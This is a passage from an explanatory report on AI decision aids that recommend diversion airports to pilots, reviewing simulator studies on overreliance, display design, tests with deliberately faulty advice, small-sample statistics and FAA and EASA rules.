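The experiment may also have made preparation easier than it would be in service. Each case began only a couple of minutes before the incident, and the pilots knew they were there to make diversion decisions. Six hours into a quiet flight, a crew might pay less attention to the table. But a crew that used the aid on every flight would know it much better than these pilots did. Nine of the 32 pilots said that continuous support helped them become familiar with the system and the situation.

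### Decision times

The researchers measured the time from when a pilot called up the aid, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot announced a decision.

| Case | Differences in average decision time |
|---|---|
| Engine failure | Compared with no AI: recommendations 85 seconds faster, continuous support 99 seconds faster, both 119 seconds faster |
| Heart attack | Both together 82 seconds faster than recommendations alone |
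| Hamburg closure | No significant differences |

The 85-second and 82-second differences are statistically significant at the 10% level the researchers used, but not at the usual 5% level. With eight pilots per version, the true differences could be much larger or smaller.

Urgency may explain the pattern. After the engine failure, pilots had time to compare several airports but not to take long over it, so a display that pointed out the good ones saved time. In the medical case, most checked only the nearest airport, which was quick even with the plain table. The Hamburg case was not urgent, and pilots took their time whichever version they had.

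Pilots were no faster with recommendations alone than with continuous support alone, and in the first two cases they tended to be slightly slower. Checking a recommendation apparently used up the time it saved. One pilot who had used the plain table predicted this problem. He said pilots want to question the computer, decide for themselves and still use everything on offer, and "then you'll probably need ages to figure it all out".

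The measurement leaves out the time pilots spent studying the table before the emergency, which favours continuous support. Leaving it out is reasonable if a crew in cruise has attention to spare, but some of the apparent saving is work the pilots had already done.

### Editing the criteria until an airport rises

Pilots who received recommendations could edit the criteria, and the researchers described some of them as negotiating with the aid in this way. Some disagreed with a preset criterion. Others were surprised that the airport they favoured was not recommended, so they relaxed or removed criteria they considered unimportant to see whether it would move up.

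If the aid then recommended their favourite airport, they took this as confirmation, although they had just told it to ignore what counted against that airport. One pilot's negotiation was arguably the most useful because he could not get the aid to recommend his favourite whatever he changed, and this made him think again.

Pilots can edit to find out which criterion keeps an airport from being recommended, but a line such as "Berlin would be recommended if braking action did not count" would save them the trial and error.

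Five pilots valued being able to edit the criteria. Pilots also wanted to pin airports to the top of the table, hide others and search for ones that were not listed. One wanted an empty column where he could enter factors the aid did not cover. In the Hamburg case, a pilot could have used it to note the traffic at each airport.

### Pilots disagree about recommendations

Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or, if their version had none, suggested adding them. Eleven rejected them or did not find them helpful. Half of all the pilots had used a version without recommendations, so some were judging a feature they had not tried.

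Supporters liked being able to focus quickly on good options. Four pilots also pointed out that an aid could counteract human errors, for example by drawing attention to a good airport the crew didn't know well. Opponents felt the aid was taking the decision away from them. One pilot who had used both kinds of support said when the answer appears immediately, it is easy to go along with it and fly to Hanover.

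All the pilots accepted the coloured marks, although seven stressed that the marks had to make sense. A pilot with continuous support felt that "I'm using the system, not that the system is using me".

Some of the pilots' suggestions would keep the recommendations but change when they appear. One was to show them only after the pilot has decided. A captain explained that he avoids telling the first officer which airport he prefers, because the first officer may simply agree. If the first officer speaks first, the captain gets an independent opinion and may notice a mistake in his own thinking.

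*Beyond Recommendations* reviews research in which delaying advice in this way reduced overreliance in other kinds of decisions. But people dislike the delay, and they get no help while they are deciding. Continuous support could fill that gap. In an urgent case, the crew would still need a way to call up the recommendation at once.

Another suggestion was to have pilots choose their criteria before seeing any recommendations, with the aid listing criteria they may have forgotten. In the Hamburg case, the criterion to add would have been "other flights diverting". The aid would not need traffic data to display this reminder, only a rule that many aircraft divert when a destination closes.

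### What fits on the first page

Pilots will use facts on the first page of the support more readily than those they have to look for. Older cockpit screens have little room for these facts. According to Watts and colleagues, the Boeing 777's page for alternate airports lists four at a time in order of arrival time, with the predicted fuel for each.

The ELP used the same kind of small screen, which had no colour. In one example, its list ran to four pages. Each airport's current weather was on a separate page, so pilots comparing the weather at five airports had to open five pages and remember what was on each.

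Meuleau and colleagues wrote that a larger screen would have let them show the wind, ceiling and visibility for every option, and that colour could have shown the severity of the risks represented by the two-letter codes. Even without colour, a few figures would show severity. "Ceiling 300 ft, minimum 200" takes more room than CE, the code for a low ceiling, but it shows the pilot how much margin is left.

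The layout may have contributed to the crashes at Colorado Springs. Each entry in the ELP's list gave the runway length, but the wind and visibility were on another page. A crew comparing entries would see the 13,000-foot runway before the strong crosswind and blowing snow. No one has tested this explanation, and pilots may have favoured long runways for other reasons. But listing the stop margin and crosswind instead of the runway length would at least not encourage that preference.

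The aid described by Watts and colleagues showed each airport's arrival time and overall score on the first page and runway length on the second. One of their eight pilots gave the display the worst possible rating because runway length was "too hard to find in the pages". Several pilots wanted a filter that would show only runways long enough for the aircraft in its current condition.

When NASA moved the ELP to the ground station, there was room for a map. The station described by Dao and colleagues showed recommended airports in green, dimmed the rest, and drew the proposed route alongside the current one. The operator could see where each option was and which storms lay in the way. But the pilots who used this station still complained that they didn't know why the planner had ranked the airports as it did. Designers who have a larger display need to use some of the extra space to explain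 the ranking.

### Making checks as easy as acceptance

The pilots in the 2014 experiment had to open a separate page for each airport to see its risk statement, and they asked Ho and colleagues to put the percentages on the main page to reduce clicking. They also wanted the airports in ranked order. The real ELP already ranked its list, but the researchers had deliberately shuffled the airports for the experiment. The pilots asked for a more detailed map, with weather and the height of the route, partly because the experiment's simplified display drew a flat path over a satellite image.

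Pilots asked Sadler and colleagues for fewer menus. The recommendation appeared in a window, but the pilots had to go through menus to reach the weather broadcast and look up the approach chart. Accepting the advice therefore took much less effort than checking it. A busy operator may skip a check for this reason alone, even when in doubt.

These pilots wanted the weather always on display and charts that open along with the recommendation. Those changes would make checking a recommendation almost as easy as accepting it. They could also show whether the pilots Sadler and colleagues observed checked less because they trusted the risk figure or because opening menus was a hassle.

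The Munich results suggest that the aid could open the charts and weather for a second airport as well as the recommended one, either the nearest or the one the pilot had been considering. The pilot could then compare the two, whereas opening only those for the recommended airport would keep the pilot's attention on it.

Putting everything on one page creates clutter, which pilots in Munich and Toulouse also disliked. The Munich pilots suggested hiding very bad options, judging the weather as a whole and showing only the noteworthy parts. Hidden airports should be easy to bring back, because an option that the aid rates as very poor may have an advantage that its assessment leaves out.

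### Filters and histograms

Another way to reduce clutter is to let pilots filter the list. Watts and colleagues tested a dial that limited the list to certain types of landing site. One turn let a crew in serious trouble include places it would normally rule out. Each pilot handled four emergencies with the dial and four without it.

Pilots chose one of the two best sites in 84% of runs with the dial and 66% without it. They took an average of 115 seconds with the dial and 104 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The dial seemed to help pilots look at fewer sites and decide sooner in emergencies they had not trained for, such as a jammed aileron, but it seemed to slow them down in familiar ones. All eight pilots said the dial improved the aid, though this is stronger evidence that they liked it than that it improved their decisions.

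One very experienced pilot had decided which sites counted as best, and the aid ranked the sites in that pilot's order, so a participant could get a perfect result by always choosing the top entry. Pilots chose it in only 58% of all runs, and only one of the eight chose it when there was a fire on board. One participant said that in a fire, the only information a pilot needs is the nearest runway, so the other seven may have disagreed with the expert's priorities rather than missed the best option.

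DLR's prototype, which Paul and colleagues tested with 14 pilots, gave them finer control. They could filter airports by approach procedure, wind, stop margin, fuel on arrival, crosswind and distance. A histogram for each criterion showed how many runways met it, which helps a pilot set a sensible limit. For example, a pilot might raise the required stop margin from 300 to 500 metres if that removes only two of 40 runways, but reconsider if it removes 35.

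Most of the pilots rated the filters, histograms, map and information box positively. The comparison view got the lowest ratings, both for helping with the decision and for ease of use. But the pilots watched the prototype over a video call and could not operate it, so their ratings are weak evidence of how easy it would be to use in a cockpit.

### Maps and comparison bars

The prototype's map marked airports with small boxes and by default showed only those that passed the filters. Most of the pilots' requests would have helped them orient themselves on the map. Twelve of the 14 wanted to see the planned route, ten wanted labels on the airports, and ten wanted the departure and destination airports in a different colour. Four asked for rings showing the distance from the aircraft. Five favoured a search box and three opposed it.

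A map quickly shows whether an airport is behind the aircraft or beyond a line of storms, which is hard to see in a table. A table is better for comparing fuel or stopping margins. The two work best together if selecting an airport in one also highlights it in the other.

In the comparison view, an upward bar meant a higher value than at the reference airport. The bar was green if a higher value was better, as with stop margin or fuel, and red if it was worse, as with crosswind or distance. Pilots therefore had to read the colour as well as the direction to know whether a difference was good or bad.

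The length of the bars was even harder to interpret, because each factor had its own scale. Suppose Airport D has 2 knots more crosswind than the reference and 900 metres less stop margin. If each is the largest difference on the list for its factor, both get a full-length red bar, although 2 knots hardly matters and 900 metres may decide whether the aircraft can stop. If the pilot then adds an airport with 20 knots more crosswind than the reference, D's crosswind bar shrinks to a tenth of its length, although nothing about D has changed.

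Scaling the bars to fixed limits would solve this. A crosswind bar could fill as the wind approaches the aircraft's limit for the day, so 12 knots would fill 80% of the bar if the limit were 15. The bar would look the same whatever other airports were on the list. If the value were printed beside it, the pilot would not have to estimate the wind from the bar's length.

### Red marks on an acceptable runway

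Colour can influence a decision even when the aid makes no recommendation. In the Hamburg case, the red marks on "medium to good" braking action at Berlin and other airports influenced pilots who considered the runways acceptable. Some pilots with continuous support looked for airports without red marks, which favoured Hanover.

Looking for a row without marks amounts to ranking the airports by their number of marks. This gives every mark the same weight, so a slightly wet runway can count as much against an airport as one that is too short. The designer sets this hidden ranking by choosing the thresholds. If the aid had accepted "medium to good" braking action, Berlin would have had one fewer mark.

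The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from colour. All three versions with AI used the colour marks, so six pilots may have chosen Hanover because of the recommendation, the red at other airports or both. A version with recommendations but no colours would have helped separate the two effects.

Red is also a poor choice for a value that only falls short of a preference, because pilots may take it to mean that the aircraft can't land there, which is what a red runway meant in DLR's prototype. It would be clearer to keep red for broken limits and mark lesser concerns with a muted colour or a short note.

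Colours also need to mean the same thing across the whole display. In the 2014 experiment, a 50% chance of a successful landing appeared in orange as "poor", while on the same page a 50% chance that an airport could meet a need such as maintenance appeared in yellow as "fair". On the landing scale, the colour changed from orange to red between 41% and 40%, a difference far smaller than the likely error in the estimate. Showing the percentage beside the colour lets pilots see when two airports with different colours are practically the same.

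Where possible, the threshold should apply to the consequence instead of the cause. Braking action matters mainly because it affects how far the aircraft rolls and how well the crew can keep it straight in a crosswind. If the aid has already calculated the stop margin and crosswind limit for the wet runway, it can mark whichever is tight. If both are comfortable, the pilot still needs to know that the runway is wet, but the runway condition entry does not need a colour.

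## Testing whether the explanation helps

In most of the experiments described so far, the aid worked as designed, so the results show whether pilots follow good advice but not whether they notice bad advice. An explanation has to help with both. A few studies, some of them decades old, deliberately gave pilots faulty or incomplete advice. The findings of these studies, and the mistakes in how they were done, are useful to anyone who has to judge a diversion aid.

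### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose an aid recommends the right airport in eight out of ten scenarios. A pilot given one kind of explanation accepts the eight good recommendations and rejects the two bad ones. A second pilot, given another kind, rejects two of the good ones and accepts both bad ones. Both pilots accept 80% of the recommendations, but the second has flown to two wrong airports.

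A test therefore needs to measure separately how many good recommendations pilots accept and how many bad ones they reject. If an explanation raises acceptance of good advice but lowers rejection of bad advice by the same amount, it has only made pilots more compliant. A rise in trust, like the one Ho and colleagues found, could also mean either that pilots judge the advice better or that they are just more compliant.

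### Deciding what the right answer is

To count good and bad recommendations, the tester has to know which airport is right. In the study by Watts and colleagues, the same expert supplied both the aid's ranking and the standard for judging the participants. The aid's advice was right by definition, so the experiment could not show what happens when the advice is wrong.

It would be better to ask several experts who have not seen the aid's ranking, and to let them name more than one acceptable airport. If the experts disagree about a scenario, the tester can still use it to study how pilots reason, but shouldn't count choosing any of the experts' airports as an error.

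The experts also need to judge each emergency separately, because pilots' priorities change with the situation. *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) describes a simulator study in which pilots exceeded the speed limits for extending the flaps more often when there was smoke, a fire or a sick passenger than when the aircraft was impaired. Some exceeded limits they had set themselves. A standard that penalised every broken limit equally would have counted some deliberate choices as mistakes.

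### Choosing the scenarios

A useful set of scenarios includes several kinds of advice.

| The aid's advice | Example | What a good explanation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and obviously so | Nearest airport is also the best | Let the pilot accept it quickly |
| Right, but surprising | Nearest airport has too much crosswind | Keep the pilot from rejecting it |
| Wrong because a fact is missing | The aid has no traffic data, and the airport is full | Remind the pilot to ask |
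| Wrong because a fact is false | Weather report is an hour old, and fog has arrived | Let the pilot see the report's age |
| Best of a bad set | Every airport breaks a limit | Show which limits, and the next-best option |

The second row matters as much as the two rows where the advice is wrong, because without it, a display that made pilots suspicious of all advice would score well.

The difficulty of the test scenarios also needs checking. In another of Pritchett's experiments, pilots responded correctly to 122 of 132 failures, so their performance showed no difference between the displays. A small trial beforehand can identify scenarios that nearly everyone gets right.

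Three groups of pilots should run each scenario, one with the aid and its explanation, one with the aid but no explanation, and one without the aid. If the pilots without the aid do as well as those with it, improving the explanation may not make the aid more useful.

### A planner that treated the forecast as certain

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues tested the three kinds of flight-planning software that Watts and colleagues later summarised. Ten airline pilots used each kind. One group could only sketch routes, another could also ask the computer for a route, and the third saw a suggested route as soon as they opened the case.

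In one case, thunderstorms blocked the way from Oakland to Joliet, and the computer's northern route was good. All ten pilots who automatically received a suggestion went north, as did nine of the ten who could ask for one. Of the ten who could only sketch routes, four went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the winds.

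In another case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, storms were scattered over a wide area. The computer treated the forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged. One pilot who could only sketch chose this route, as did three who could ask for suggestions and four who saw one automatically.

Nine of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the computer's suggestion worked out routes on both sides of the storms, more than in either of the other groups. But some rejected the western route because of turbulence near the end of the flight, then returned to the computer's route without considering how the storms beside it might develop. Counting only the alternatives they explored would have made this group look the most careful.

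The difference between four pilots and one could also be due to chance. If the two versions were equally likely to lead pilots to the poor route, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur about 15% of the time.

In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (1993), Layton, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith, McCoy and Layton drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997) and concluded that an early recommendation can significantly affect how people assess a situation and compare their options. A poor recommendation can strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

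Brittleness here means software can fail in situations its designers did not foresee or chose to simplify. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person, but it is weaker if the recommendation shapes that person's view of the problem from the start.

These experiments varied when the suggestion appeared, not how the tool explained it. A tester could use the same design to test an explanation by adding a group that sees the line "assumes the storms move as forecast" beside the route. The line would have helped if fewer pilots in that group chose the eastern route and just as many chose the good northern route in the Oakland case.

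### A display that named the wrong engine

In Pritchett's first experiment, twelve US Army helicopter pilots flew a full-motion simulator with an extra screen that identified failures. Depending on the trial, the screen gave anything from a general diagnosis to instructions for recovery. Each pilot faced 14 failures, and the screen's information was correct for the first 13.

In the last scenario, the first engine was losing power and the second was keeping the helicopter in the air. The screen displayed a diagnosis of a broken shaft on the second engine and an instruction to shut that engine down. One instrument reading seemed to fit this diagnosis, but the torque gauges, which show how much turning force each engine delivers, contradicted it.

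| What the pilot did | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Disregarded the screen and handled the real failure correctly | 5 |
| Shut down the good engine without checking, and crashed | 4 |
| Reduced power on the good engine, then noticed the conflict and recovered | 2 |
| Reduced power on the good engine, stopped, and landed without resolving the conflict | 1 |

All 12 pilots had correctly handled a similar failure earlier in the session, so they knew the procedure. The pilots who crashed had about as many flying hours as the others, so inexperience doesn't explain the crashes either.

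The order of the trials probably contributed. After 13 correct messages, a pilot has some reason to believe the next one. This is realistic, because a diversion aid in service would also be right most of the time. But the faulty message always came last, when pilots may have been tired. A tester could vary which scenario contains the error from pilot to pilot, as long as some correct advice comes first. Each pilot should see few errors, because pilots who catch one will start looking for others.

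All the pilots in the last case saw the same message, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better explanation would have prevented the crashes. The message named a failure and an action but gave no evidence. If it had added "torque on engine 2 is low", the pilots could have compared that with a gauge that showed the opposite. A diversion aid can let pilots make the same kind of check by displaying the wind or visibility it used.

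More detail did not always seem useful to these pilots. The screen had six levels of detail, and the share of pilots who found it helpful rose over the first three and then stayed about the same. Fewer pilots said it had sped up their decision at the highest level, which gave instructions, than at the level below.

### Planning the descent in an emergency

Once a crew has chosen an airport, it still has to plan when to descend, turn, slow down and extend the flaps. Pritchett's second experiment tested an aid for this task, the Emergency Flight Planner. Twelve airline pilots flew a desktop simulator of a Boeing 747-400. They had 15 minutes to plan each approach while an imaginary first officer flew, and then they flew the approach themselves.

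Each pilot flew six emergencies, two with each of three sets of tools. The first set was paper charts and a circular slide rule. The second added a basic version of the aid, which predicted the flight path from a list of actions the pilot entered. In the third, the aid started with a complete plan that the pilot could accept, change or ignore.

In 6 of the 72 runs, the pilot had not established a stable approach by 500 feet above the ground. Four of these runs involved rapid descents in urgent emergencies. In five of the six, the pilot was not using the aid as the main reference. This is at most weak evidence that the aid helps, because a third of all runs had no aid and pilots often ignored it when they had it. Pritchett calls the evidence very preliminary.

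Pilots who used the basic version took longer to land and reported a higher workload while planning. The plans they built with it were on average a minute and a half longer than the prepared ones. Pilots clearly preferred the version with a prepared plan, but they did not land significantly sooner with it than with charts alone. If Pritchett had asked only which tool they liked, the prepared plan would have looked like a clear improvement on the charts.

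A seventh run tested an error in the aid. The aircraft had lost some of its ability to turn left, but the aid planned a path as if the right turn were limited. Eight pilots had the aid, and four of them followed its plan. Another four pilots had only charts. Three of the four who followed the plan flew past the line to the runway and had to turn back, compared with two of the other eight pilots. The overshoots in runs with the aid added about three minutes and 12 nautical miles, a delay that could matter a great deal with a fire on board.

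Some pilots ignored the prepared plans because they doubted that the plans were valid or didn't know how the aid had produced them. A later NASA-funded experiment tested the effect of adding that information. Pilots had to evaluate emergency flight plans quickly, each shown as both a path and a list of actions. Some lists gave the rationale for critical actions or emphasised which actions had to follow a particular order. Including the rationale improved some aspects of the pilots' reasoning about the plan.

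A rationale makes it easier to see when an action no longer makes sense. A pilot who reads "descend now to stay below the icing" can ignore the instruction if the icing has gone, but "descend now" alone wouldn't show that icing was the reason. Similarly, a pilot who reads that an airport was "chosen because Denver is closed" knows to reconsider it if Denver reopens.

### What to record

The pilot's choice of airport is the most important result, but pilots can choose well by luck. In the Munich experiment, some avoided a full airport without thinking about the traffic. Recording the reasons pilots give, preferably while they are deciding, distinguishes those who found the problem from those who were lucky.

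To test whether an explanation helps pilots check the advice, the tester should decide beforehand which action would reveal the aid's error and record whether the pilot takes it. If the aid uses an old weather report, that action is opening the current one. Counting everything the pilot does is a poor substitute. Watts and colleagues found that pilots who opened the details of more landing sites took much longer (a correlation of 0.74) but did not choose significantly better sites.

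Questions about information that matters to the decision can reveal whether pilots have understood the display. Watts and colleagues blanked the screens after each run and asked ten questions about the situation. Pilots answered about half of them correctly. Some questions were about the identifiers of fictional airports, which pilots have no reason to remember after choosing where to land. Asking "Does the fuel figure include the final reserve?" or "What would make you change your mind about this airport?" would reveal more.

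Timing needs a clear start and finish. Pritchett had to discard the response times from the helicopter experiment because it wasn't clear whether a response began when the pilot spoke, reached for a switch or completed the action. Watts and colleagues avoided this by timing from the start of the emergency to the press of the button that activated the new route.

Whether a decision is fast enough depends on the emergency. In the same study, one pilot took 218 seconds after an engine failed during the climb, and the expert considered this too long at that altitude. The same delay might have been reasonable in cruise with plenty of fuel.

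Trust is still worth measuring, if only to compare it with behaviour. Pilots should rate it after each scenario, before they find out whether the advice was right. If they trust the aid as much after a bad recommendation as after a good one, they probably haven't noticed the difference.

### Adding time pressure

An explanation that works in a quiet room may fail when the crew has only two minutes. The simplest test is to run comparable scenarios with and without time pressure. The pressure should come from the flight itself, with the aircraft moving, the fuel running down, a captain asking for a decision and a controller calling on the radio.

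Surprise is harder to create, because pilots who volunteer for such a study expect an emergency. Watts and colleagues started each emergency at a different moment, between 45 and 105 seconds into the run, and included one run in which nothing went wrong. They also told the pilots, falsely, that their pay depended on how well they did, and corrected this afterwards. None of this comes close to reproducing the surprise of an emergency six hours into a night flight. Longer runs with ordinary tasks would help, though they use up expensive simulator time.

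Dispatchers and controllers need their own tests. A dispatcher might handle six diversions at once, one of them with a wrong recommendation. For a controller, the error could be in the message the aid sends, such as a fuel figure that leaves out the reserve. The tester would see whether the controller questions the figure and how the mistake affects other traffic.

### What a test with eight pilots can show

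Professional pilots are hard to recruit, so most of these studies are small. In the Hamburg case of the Munich experiment, six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover, compared with one of the eight who had no AI. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the recommendations had no effect.

Seven of the 16 pilots chose Hanover without regard to traffic. If the version they used made no difference, those seven could be any of the 16, which gives 11,440 possible combinations. In 28 × 8 = 224 of them, six of the seven are in the group with recommendations and one is in the other group. In another 8, all seven are in the group with recommendations. The chance of a result at least this uneven in that direction is therefore:

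(224 + 8) / 11,440 = 232 / 11,440 ≈ 0.02

The p-value of 0.02 comes from a one-sided test, which only counts results where recommendations do harm. A two-sided test, which would also count results where they help, would give 0.04. Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to make the error (6/8 divided by 1/8). A common way to calculate a 95% interval for such a ratio uses its logarithm, whose standard error here is:

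√(1/6 − 1/8 + 1/1 − 1/8) ≈ 0.957

Multiplying this by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 6.5, so the interval runs from 6 / 6.5, or 0.92, to 6 × 6.5, or 39. That range extends from recommendations making the error slightly less likely to making it 39 times as likely.

The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, even though the test was significant. This is because the interval relies on an approximation that works poorly when a count is as low as 1, while Fisher's test is exact. But the result is fragile by either method. The one-sided p-value would have been 0.07 if one more pilot without AI had made the error, or 0.06 if one fewer pilot with recommendations had made it. The experiment also compared three versions of the aid with no AI, so there were three opportunities for a difference to arise by chance.

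Recommendations alone probably led more pilots into this error. The data don't show that they make such errors six times as likely, or that the same would happen with another aid or emergency.

Small samples are even less able to show that a problem is absent. Suppose 12 pilots test an aid and none of them accepts a wrong recommendation. If the true rate of accepting wrong recommendations were 22%, this result would still occur about one time in 20, so the test can't rule out a rate that high. Ruling out a rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 pilots, none of whom accepted a wrong recommendation.

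A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Watts and colleagues found no significant difference in decision time between their two displays, but they put the power of that comparison at 7%. Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 40% to 20% with 80% power takes about 80 pilots per group.

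Repeated runs only partly make up for a lack of pilots. The 72 runs in Pritchett's second experiment came from 12 people, and one pilot who habitually descends too fast could produce several bad approaches, so the analysis has to account for who flew each run. A small test is best used to find and correct faults, such as a misleading label, before a larger test.

### What regulators ask for

US and European rules for airliner cockpits do not mention explanations of recommendations, but some of their requirements are relevant. The FAA's rule on equipment for flight crews, 14 CFR 25.1302, requires information to be clear, unambiguous and precise enough for the task. The crew must be able to use it in a way that suits the task's urgency, and the equipment must behave predictably. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a corresponding rule. Both rules apply to equipment installed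 in the aircraft, so they would not cover a ground station like the one NASA built for the ACFP. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and plans, not requirements.

EASA's guidance on machine learning goes further. A 2024 concept paper sets objectives for "operational explainability", meaning explanations for the people who use a system in service. EASA followed it in November 2025 with a formal proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07. The concept paper is aimed at machine learning, so it would be relevant to the models DLR trained on pilots' choices, but less so to a planner like the ELP, which calculates risk with a fixed formula.

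Several of the concept paper's objectives are specific enough to test.

| What EASA's 2024 guidance asks for | How a test could check it |
|---|---|
| Clear and unambiguous explanations | Ask pilots what each figure, colour and symbol means, and count the misreadings |
| Explanations that help the user judge whether the output is appropriate | Compare how often pilots accept good and bad recommendations, with and without the explanation |
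| Timing that suits the urgency of the situation | Measure decisions under time pressure with the reasons shown at once, on request or not at all |
| Valid explanations | Change the factor given as the main reason, and see whether the ranking changes as the explanation implies |
| An indication of how reliable the output is | Check whether approaches rated at 80% succeed about 80% of the time |

The last two checks need few pilots or none. A developer can run thousands of scenarios through the software to find explanations that don't match the ranking, and can compare risk figures with simulated approaches. Doing these checks first would save the pilots' time for the check in the second row, because only people can show whether an explanation helps them reject bad advice.
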